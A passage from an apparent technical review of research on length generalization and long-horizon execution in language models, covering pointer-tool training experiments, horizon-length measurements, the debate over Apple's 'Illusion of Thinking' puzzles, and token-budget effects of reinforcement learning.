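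| Whether *p* appears in a list joined by "or" | very narrow | answering at once |
| Pigeonhole problems | narrow and very deep | answering at once |

A pigeonhole problem asks whether some pigeons must share a hole, given which holes each may use. Proofs can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes. On these problems, a model with seven billion parameters was up to 50 percentage points more accurate when it answered directly than when it wrote a proof first. On broad sets, the advantage of writing a proof was clearest for larger models. The overall pattern was the same in three model families.

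Models that wrote proofs often failed on deep statements because they never finished. Tong and colleagues counted an attempt as wrong if the model reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without giving an answer. Among attempts that finished, models that wrote proofs generally made fewer mistakes than models that did not. However, a correct answer did not guarantee that the proof before it was valid.

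The narrow sets also suit models that answer directly, without writing out a proof. Attention can search a list for *p* in one pass, while the written proof takes many steps. The pigeonhole set contains about 51,000 statements, but they come from only 36 problems with the brackets placed differently. Moving the brackets changes the length of the proof search but not the answer. If versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and test sets, a model could do well by recognizing the problem, without a general method for pigeonhole problems.

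To check that the pattern was not limited to logic, Tong and colleagues built a simpler task for a one-layer transformer. Symbols formed several separate chains, such as A → B → C → D, and the model had to decide whether one symbol led to another. Breadth was the number of chains, and depth was the number of symbols in each. The model was trained on pairs that were close together and tested on pairs that were far apart. Pairs for which the correct answer was "no" always came from different chains, so the model only had to decide whether two symbols belonged to the same chain.

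When the model answered immediately, accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly with the square of the number of chains. When it first listed every symbol in the second symbol's chain, accuracy stayed high regardless of the number of chains. Once the model has written the list, it only has to check whether the first symbol is in it, however far apart the two symbols are. The list is also equally long for close and distant pairs, so a harder problem never requires a longer trace than in training. A shorter trace that stopped as soon as it reached the first symbol generalized much worse.

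Depth had the opposite effect, because longer chains mean longer lists, in which the one relevant symbol gets a smaller share of the attention. To handle chains twice as long, a model that answered at once needed vectors twice as large, while one that wrote the list needed vectors four times as large. Tong and colleagues do not think this fully explains the failures on logic, where the large models mainly had trouble finishing their proofs.

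## Training experiments: short tool-use traces tested on longer problems

The theorem about interactive memory tools applies to a learner that matches strings. To find out whether ordinary training gives the same result, Malach and colleagues trained several kinds of network on short traces containing commands to an external memory, then tested them on much longer problems. The networks included transformers, which the theorem does not cover.

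### Adding 123 and 45 with two pointers

The tool is similar to the tape in the theorem, which the model reads by moving a pointer one step at a time. Here the model can use several pointers but cannot overwrite anything. The tool adds the model's thoughts and answers, but not commands or their results, to the stored text, where a pointer can reach them later.

To add 123 and 45, the model moves pointer 1 to the right until the tool returns the plus sign, and pointer 2 until it returns the equals sign. It then moves each pointer back one token, onto the last digit of its number, and adds column by column.

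| Stage | Pointer 1 returns | Pointer 2 returns | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 | 5 | 8, carry 0 |
| Tens | 2 | 4 | 6, carry 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 | + | 1, carry 0 |
| End of the sum | | | a marker that opens the answer |
| Copying | | 1, carry 0 | 1 |
| Copying | | 6, carry 0 | 6 |
| Copying | | 8, carry 0 | 8 |

The column results are in reverse order, so pointer 2 moves right to the marker and then reads them from right to left.

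Longer numbers only add steps of the same kind. If each command and each result is one token, the trace has roughly 26 tokens per digit, or 130 for five-digit numbers and 26,000 for 1,000-digit numbers.

### Which networks extrapolated

After training on sums of up to five digits, Mamba and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without error. Pythia, a transformer of about the same size as Mamba, failed on sums longer than those in training. An attempt counted as correct only if the whole trace was right.

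Malach and colleagues also trained models to multiply a long number by a one- or two-digit number, to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and to evaluate logical graphs. A logical graph is a list of definitions such as `v191 = not v872` and `v539 = v622 and not v191`. To find v539, the model searches the text for v622 and v191, finds that v191 depends on v872, and searches for v872 too. The search tool returns every line that contains a given name.

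The table shows the largest problem size at which each model still had at least 5% accuracy, and its accuracy at that size. The training problems had up to 10 digits, 10 nodes or 8 discs.

| Model | Times one digit | Times two digits | Logical graph | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 nodes (98%) | 12 discs (49%) |
| LSTM | 500 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) | 1,000 nodes (100%) | 8 discs (100%) |
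| GRU, another recurrent network | 500 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) | 1,000 nodes (100%) | 8 discs (100%) |
| Pythia, a transformer | 20 digits (79%) | 14 digits (12%) | 1,000 nodes (5%) | 8 discs (100%) |
| Mistral-style transformer | 13 digits (25%) | 20 digits (33%) | 500 nodes (9%) | 8 discs (100%) |

The transformers had the same traces and tools and learned the eight-disc puzzle perfectly, but they failed on longer problems, so access to a tool does not produce length generalization on its own. The LSTM and GRU multiplied 500-digit numbers by one digit perfectly, but their accuracy fell below 5% at the next length tested.

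Solving the twelve-disc puzzle takes 4,095 moves, compared with 255 for eight discs. The model rewrites the position of every disc after each move, so the full trace has more than 385,000 tokens. If errors were independent, 49% accuracy would mean fewer than two errors per million tokens. Mamba reached 49% in the best of ten training runs, and the others varied widely even though it always got at least 99.75% of tokens right. None of the ten Pythia runs worked beyond eight discs. No model trained on a recursive version of the procedure, with up to seven discs, worked beyond nine.

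For the other tasks, Malach and colleagues searched over training settings and reported the better of two runs. The table therefore shows what these networks can learn, and typical runs may do worse. In a separate multiplication test, Mamba's results became more stable when it was trained more and on numbers of up to 20 digits.

### Taking away the tool or the reasoning

Mamba needed both reasoning and many tool calls to succeed at addition. Malach and colleagues trained it on five-digit sums in four other ways.

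| What the model does | Five-digit sums | Longer sums |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the answer at once | perfect | little or no success |
| Writes the answer at once, in reverse | perfect | little or no success |
| Makes one call to a calculator | perfect | little or no success |
| Writes the whole pointer trace, including the tool's results | poor | not applicable |

With a calculator, the model only has to copy two numbers into the command and the result into its answer, so its failures on longer sums must come from copying. The memory limit for fixed-memory models is far too high to explain these failures, so the model presumably learned a way of copying that works only for short numbers.

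In the last row, the model has to work out what each pointer would have returned by tracking the pointer's position and recalling the digit there. Mamba could not learn this even for five digits, so the tool was doing the hardest part of the task, even though it did no addition.

*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to search an image for switches by looking at one small area at a time. Marks on the switches it had already visited, a simpler kind of external memory, made the model much easier to train.

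### Why the transformers failed

In theory, a transformer could learn a rule from these traces that works at every length. Ordinary training evidently found something else.

One possible cause is the growing context, because irrelevant steps dilute a transformer's attention. The effect may be too small to notice in short tests. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, proves that a model can pass every test up to any chosen length and still fail on longer ones, by adding a faulty attention head to a correct model. Suppose this head gives the first token as much weight as 305 ordinary tokens, and the model makes a mistake once the ordinary tokens hold more than a quarter of the attention. A hundred ordinary tokens hold 24.7% and 102 hold 25.1%, so the model passes tests with up to 100 of them but fails at 102. The proof does not show that training tends to produce such a model.

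Another possible cause is how the models encode position. Pythia and the Mistral-style model both use rotary encodings, which make attention depend on how far back a token is, and longer traces contain distances that never occurred in training. More generally, *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) proves that short examples cannot determine what a learner does on long inputs if its decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count. The paper's own model can only detect whether two readings of a built-in memory match. Its controller learned from strings of up to 40 symbols and solved tasks such as binary addition at lengths up to 500. A transformer that reversed 40-symbol strings perfectly performed at chance by length 50.

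The pointer tool keeps positions out of the trace, but a transformer with rotary encodings still has access to them.

Three further results from Malach and colleagues help to separate these causes:

- The Mistral-style model attends to only the last 512 tokens in each layer, so its memory is fixed, yet it barely extrapolated. A five-digit sum takes far fewer than 512 tokens, so longer sums can still introduce unfamiliar distances within that window.
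- A hybrid of Mamba and ordinary attention layers went from five digits to 1,000 without error, although its memory grows with the text. It follows a design called Jamba, which normally has no position encodings.
- A transformer that reads text in short segments and passes ten memory vectors from one to the next was perfect on five-digit sums but did not extrapolate.

The first two results fit the position explanation better than the growing-context one. The segmented transformer's result fits neither, since its memory is fixed and its segments have at most 64 tokens. Perhaps it never learned to carry information reliably across many segments. Training Pythia on the same traces with different position encodings would be a more direct test, but Malach and colleagues do not report doing this.

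Fixed memory doesn't guarantee that a model will handle longer inputs either. In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Mamba's performance falls sharply on text longer than its pretraining contexts. Some architectures can add numbers longer than those in training without a tool. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a transformer with learned position encodings trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits scored 0% at 100 digits, while a modified architecture that can learn the rule for carrying scored 100% up to 1,000 digits.

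### Transformers that do extrapolate

A transformer can follow much longer traces if something outside it keeps each input short. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to run programs in a small programming language. At each step, the model looks up a definition or value, or simplifies part of an expression. When it finishes a subproblem, an outside rule deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only the result.

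The training programs had traces of up to 128 lines. The hand-written test programs, which included binary multiplication and a search for solutions to logical formulas, had traces of up to 7,552 lines. The model predicted every token correctly across about 225,000 steps. Like Pythia, it used rotary encodings, so these encodings do not prevent a model from handling long traces.

However, the model never had to read longer text than it did in training. The training window was 4,096 tokens, and no test step needed more than about 2,200. The problems were also small, with numbers of at most ten bits and formulas of at most four variables. Xu and colleagues trained only one model, so it is unclear how often training would succeed.

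Mohsenvand removed the history altogether, using a pretrained model with 0.8 billion parameters that combines attention with fixed-memory layers. At each step, the model receives an image of just three worksheet cells and writes a digit, a carry and the next operation. An ordinary program then records the results and gives it the next three cells. Only 2,446 such views are possible in the procedures it uses, so Mohsenvand trained the model on all of them and checked its output on each. If the model is right on every view and the surrounding program is correct, the answer will be right for numbers of any length. The model solved all 220 test problems, including sums of up to 1,000 digits.

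Every view in a long calculation is one this model saw in training, so length generalization only requires the training data to cover every case. But the surrounding program does more than Malach and colleagues' tool, because it controls where the model looks, whereas their models had to issue every pointer movement themselves.

*Extrapolation by Association* found that transformers can handle longer inputs in a task than they saw for that task in training if they are also trained on longer examples of a related task. Malach and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Mamba on multiplication and addition together. Addition helped most after 500 training steps, and by 800 steps the models generalized well without it.

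### Repairing a larger program

The arithmetic traces follow procedures that researchers wrote out in full. Malach and colleagues also tried a task where some traces came from another language model. Each problem was a small program with one function per file. The main function defined a variable that a distant function needed, but the functions in between did not pass it along. To repair the program, the model had to edit every function on the way.

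They collected about 100,000 traces from each of three agents, on programs with 4 to 16 functions:

- A scripted agent printed all the files and then made all the edits.
- A scripted interactive agent ran the program, edited up to three files, ran it again, and continued until the errors stopped.
- A language model with 32 billion parameters worked through a command line.

They then fine-tuned pretrained Mamba and Pythia models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on the traces. Both did well on small programs, where Pythia imitated the language model better, with a success rate above 90%. On programs with more than 16 functions, Mamba was much more accurate than Pythia after training on either kind of interactive trace. After training on traces from the agent that printed everything at once, Mamba failed on large programs and Pythia did better.

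This matches the arithmetic results, in a setting closer to real use. Malach and colleagues also rescaled Pythia's position encodings for longer text, which had mixed effects but did not remove its weakness. In another test, the models answered questions about a series of dated texts, which they fetched one at a time. Both models trained on problems with up to five texts, and Mamba did better than Pythia on problems with up to 25.

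However, the language model's instructions described the bug, the fix, and a procedure of working on three files at a time, so it did not have to discover the repair method. Malach and colleagues also kept only those of its traces that were successful and shorter than average.

### Learning when to call a tool

In the pointer experiments, every training trace uses the tool, so the models never have to decide whether to use it. Mohsenvand trained a version of the worksheet model to make that decision in conversation. The training data included about 3,150 artificial dialogues, roughly 30% of which did not need the worksheet.

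On requests with new wording, 99.4% of the model's calls were appropriate, and it made a call in 98.9% of the cases that needed one. Before this training, the same model with four examples in its prompt made a call in 80.9% of those cases. The trained model had more trouble deciding what to calculate than when to call, and it set up about 7% of word problems incorrectly.

The training also lowered accuracy on 1,069 new school word problems, from 54.9% to 49.1%. The model did worse whether or not it used the worksheet, so the training had probably weakened its reasoning.

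### What the traces already contain

A pointer trace gives the model an entire algorithm, including the thoughts that record its progress. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) left out those thoughts in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*. They trained a small recurrent network that moves over a grid of symbols, using records of what an expert program read and wrote and where it moved, but not the program's internal state. The network learned decimal addition from 225 examples with numbers of at most three digits, and it made no errors in tests with up to 2,450 digits. The longest addition traces had 70 steps in training and about 12 million in testing.

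The network therefore had to learn on its own what to remember. But the expert still supplied the method, and Papazov and colleagues gave the network exactly as many memory dimensions as the expert had states.

Xu and colleagues' model can run a new algorithm without retraining, but a person has to write the program first. None of these experiments shows a model finding an algorithm on short problems and then using it on long ones.

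The experiments also don't show whether a model can recover from a mistake. The scripted arithmetic traces contain no errors, so they include no examples of corrections. Malach and colleagues' scoring for addition would count even a corrected mistake as a failure, because it requires the whole trace to match.

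## Measurements: how many steps pretrained models carry out without tools

Outsiders who test a commercial model rarely know the length of the longest problem in its training data. They can still measure how well it carries out a procedure by counting the steps it completes before its first mistake.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, convert the accuracy of a single step into a number of steps. Setting *p*ᴴ, the chance that *H* steps all succeed at a step accuracy of *p*, equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *H* gives the horizon length:

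*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When *p* is close to 1, the horizon at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising *p* from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

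Like *p*ᴴ, the formula assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and are never corrected. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and the error rate in their experiments was not constant.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Their main task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

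Sinha and colleagues tested seven open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply with only the total. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

Accuracy per turn started near 100% and fell as the conversation went on. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same horizon. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so the decline is not just the effect of carrying old mistakes forward.

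The number of steps a model can execute depends heavily on what each step involves. Models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers they received directly, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. Similarly, in the 2026 study *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3 models kept a simple counter correctly when each turn added only 1.

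### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could fall over time because the text gets longer, or because the text increasingly contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total may be likely.

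Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained more errors. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the three.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove self-conditioning in the Gemma3 models, but "thinking" did in the Qwen3 models. Thinking is the industry's name for long reasoning that a model learns, through reinforcement learning, to write before it answers. With thinking switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong.

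Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a text in its existing pattern. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts its thinking anew each turn. The thinking they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

Removing old text also helped Gemma3-12B, a model without thinking, which kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, but many tasks require information from much earlier. Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the checks.

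Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of AI agents' failed attempts at three more realistic tests. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it, depending on the test. This is weaker evidence than the results from injecting errors, since an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons.

### How many steps fit in one answer

In another version of the task, the model receives all the words at once and has to give only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

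| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning | fewer than 4 words |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, so most of the difference between those two rows comes from thinking. In a test on Gemma3-12B, having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer used as many tokens as written reasoning but helped far less.

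These horizons use an 80% threshold, so they are shorter than they would be at 50%. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps, and its horizon at 50% would be about 6,800 steps.

The figures are also rough, because cost limited Sinha and colleagues to 20 to 50 lists per test for the commercial models. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 58% to 92%. The difference between Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet could therefore easily be due to chance, but GPT-5's lead is probably real.

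Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it without writing any steps. A future model might score well this way without being better at long procedures. To guard against this, Sinha and colleagues also had models multiply a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, a task for which theorists generally expect no such shortcut. Without written reasoning, models could not multiply even two matrices, though that takes several multiplications and additions. Written reasoning again made much longer chains possible.

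### Four puzzles of adjustable size

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from similar failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move *n* discs to another peg, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
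| Checker Jumping | swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for *n* = 3 |
| Blocks World | rearrange stacks of *n* blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to *n* |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without thinking, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They had to list every move, and a program checked each one. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

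On small puzzles, models without thinking did at least as well as thinking models and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero with or without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves.

A model's success rate can drop sharply even if the model is still following the procedure. Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if accuracy per move stays constant, each disc roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves seven discs 90% of the time would solve eight discs about 81% of the time, nine 66%, ten 43% and eleven 19%.

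The positions of the first errors, however, do not fit a constant error rate, because errors were more frequent in larger puzzles, even near the beginning. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023, which is the average for a model with 99% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, a model would solve a five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 73% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on it. With twelve discs, the same model sometimes failed before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten.

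The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most attempts were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this drop as a fundamental limit on how well reasoning scales. But token counts do not show why a model stops, and the models may have learned to write less on problems they rarely solve.

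### Output limits

One objection is that the models ran out of room to list their moves. The best-known version is in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). According to a footnote, the language model Claude Opus contributed enough to be first author, but the preprint server's rules do not allow this. Lawsen credits the model with most of the writing.

The paper spread widely as a rebuttal of the Apple study. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's account of it as "obvious satire" that readers took seriously. Some researchers nonetheless cite it as an ordinary reply, including Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*. Its authorship is no reason to trust it, but readers can check some of its arguments independently.

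Output limits do not explain the failures on the puzzles where the collapse began. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that, at about 12 tokens per move, the solution takes 3,060 tokens for eight discs and 12,276 for ten. Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move puts the limit at twelve or thirteen discs. In the current version of the paper, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before that and argues instead that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long.

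Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight discs, the first wrong move comes around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it would not explain an illegal move at step 40. They also removed puzzles with more than twelve discs from the revised paper. A weaker form of the objection still stands: a model that expects a long answer might work less carefully from the start.

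Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached in the previous one. The model still failed at about eight discs, though no answer had to be long. The number of tokens per request also fell on the harder puzzles.

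However, splitting the list doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right. It also requires the model to work out what to do next from a half-finished position. Others have since completed a Tower of Hanoi with about a million moves by using a separate request for each move, along with other safeguards.

Random token choice was not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it solved no eight-disc puzzles. With the usual random choices, it solved 18% of them and failed at nine discs.

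### Unsolvable river crossings

Lawsen was right about a different flaw in the original study, which included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs of actors and agents when the boat holds three people.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these unsolvable puzzles from the revised paper. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The unsolvable puzzles therefore did not cause the collapse, though they made the results on larger sizes meaningless.

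When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved some with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. Its successes show that the failures Apple reported were not common to all reasoning models of the time. They do not contradict Apple's results, because Apple had not tested this model.

Comparing the two boats shows why the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In a boat for four, one pair can act as the crew, taking another pair across and returning for the next. Everyone stays with their own agent, so no rule is broken, and 100 pairs take 197 moves. A boat for three cannot carry two pairs, so the solver has to search for a less obvious sequence.

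### Knowing a method and carrying it out

The deeper disagreement is about what the failures mean. Shojaee and colleagues added a solution algorithm to the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. They see this as evidence of a limit in reasoning, since following an algorithm should be easier than finding one. Sinha and colleagues argue from the same result that a model that follows the right plan for many moves and then makes a mistake has failed at execution, and may have no difficulty with reasoning.

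The result for Checker Jumping is less informative than it seems, because the algorithm in the prompt tries every possible move and backtracks when it reaches a dead end, so the models still had to search for the solution. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, but following it without tools requires keeping track of several unfinished subproblems at once.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used a simpler rule for the same puzzle. To find which disc to move at step *n*, the model writes *n* in binary and finds the position of the last 1. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so step 12 moves the third-smallest disc. They also gave the discs random labels so that a memorized list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased, which supports the view that execution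 was the problem.

Lawsen asked four models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs, instead of a list of the moves. The programs were mostly correct, though the test was too small for a reliable estimate. But many textbooks contain such programs, so a model can write one from memory. The result shows that the models could state the method, which is compatible with either interpretation.

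Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They argue that a model that cannot carry out a series of steps reliably is unlikely to write complex programs or coordinate several tools. But writing a short program that solves the fifteen-disc Tower of Hanoi takes far fewer steps than listing all 32,767 moves, so a model can be reliable enough to write the program but not to list the moves. Whether the failures count as failures of reasoning depends partly on whether reasoning is defined to include long, exact execution, which the experiments cannot settle.

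### Why accuracy can drop suddenly

Raju and Netrapalli also found that a constant, independent error rate fits measured accuracy poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. Repetitive tasks reuse the same few symbols, so the errors tend to point in the same direction and their total grows in proportion to the length of the problem.

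Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, *r*, describes the amount of noise, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For a problem of length *c*, the case *q* = 2 gives a simple expression:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to 50% accuracy at length 100.

| Problem length | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors |
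|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% on short problems and then drops steeply on longer ones, so it can appear to collapse even when the model uses the same method throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three thinking models, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect this model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, because the formula worked once the prompt required a particular method.

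The good fit does not prove the explanation, because Raju and Netrapalli did not measure errors in attention directly, and a version of the formula in which errors add up more slowly fitted about as well. But the explanation did lead them to a remedy. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with a power of *x*, so that 352 became 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2, and multiply the resulting polynomials. With these labels, which resemble the signposts of Kraus and colleagues, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

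In other tasks, a few difficult steps cause most of the failures. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asked for single moves from positions throughout each puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve discs, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at every position. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right at most positions but wrong more than half the time at a few. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on larger boards. Both models were set to low reasoning effort.

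Average step accuracy can be misleading when one step is much harder than the others. Suppose that 167 of a puzzle's 168 steps succeed 99.99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The average is about 99.5%, which would give a 40% chance of solving the puzzle if every step were equally accurate. The real chance is just under 10%. Asking for the difficult step many times and taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake.

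The difficult positions mostly differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé attribute the difficulty to the individual models rather than to the puzzle.

### Unknown training lengths

None of these tests measures length generalization in the strict sense, because the researchers do not know what the models trained on. GPT-5 may have learned from reasoning traces as long as those it needs to add 2,176 numbers. A model may also have seen complete eight-disc solutions in training and still make a mistake when it writes one out.

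Training data may also partly explain why models do better on some puzzles than on others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not the three-pair river crossing, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so they advise against comparing difficulty across puzzles.

Newly generated problems only partly remove this uncertainty. Sinha and colleagues assign random numbers to the words for each test, so a model cannot have memorized the answers, but its training may still have included long sums of the same kind.

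### Tests of newer models

Solving long problems without tools remained difficult for several models released after these studies. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It again reports that performance collapses sharply once a problem requires too many steps.

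*LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at a 2026 conference, contains 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short to state but takes tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens to solve. Leading models can carry out the individual steps. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Unlike the running sum, these problems also require the model to plan its way through many connected steps, so the low scores reflect planning as well as execution. Newer models may do considerably better.

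In results from November 2026, small differences still add up in newer models, though the tasks allow tools. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Their rates for passing all six segments were 47% and 16%. These figures do not test whether the error rate is constant, because the averages come from the same six pass rates that determine the final result.

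## Measurements: reasoning past the training budget and across fresh contexts

When researchers train a model by reinforcement learning, they usually set a token budget, and an attempt that reaches it without an answer earns no reward. The budget limits how long a trace can be in training, so raising it at test time directly tests length generalization.

### Accuracy above the budget

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small open models with fixed budgets and tested them on 60 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, after different kinds of training.

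| Training | 8,000 tokens at test | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% | 34% | 65% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems, 8,000-token budget | 50% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| The same on easy word problems | 21% | 53% | 71% | 72% |
| Imitating its own solutions that ended within 4,000 tokens | 8% | 30% | 64% | 83% |
| Imitating its own solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens | 19% | 26% | 38% | 40% |

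Training on hard problems helped greatly when the model had 8,000 tokens available, but the trained model did not improve with more than 16,000 and ended up scoring well below the original model. With 64,000 tokens available, models trained this way used about 6,000 on average, while the original used 27,000. All 18 runs of the main experiment, across three model families, showed the same reversal.

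Much of the gain at 8,000 tokens comes from finishing in time. The original model hit that limit on 95% of the problems, usually before giving an answer.

The last two rows help identify the cause. In both, the model learned by imitating short, correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Training on solutions that had ended naturally did no harm at 64,000 tokens, but training on solutions that the researchers had cut off and completed with a forced answer did. Easy word problems rarely reach the limit, which would explain why training on them did less harm. Most of these figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the 83% is not clearly better than the original's 79%.

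The loss was also much smaller outside mathematics. On graduate-level science questions and coding problems, the model with the 8,000-token budget scored within about two points of the original at 64,000 tokens. It used less than half as many tokens on science and about a fifth as many on coding.

### Training a model to keep searching

Some training does carry over to larger token budgets. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins by confirming that open reasoning models can fail to benefit from a larger budget. The models tested gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, although 32,000 was at most about twice their training budgets.

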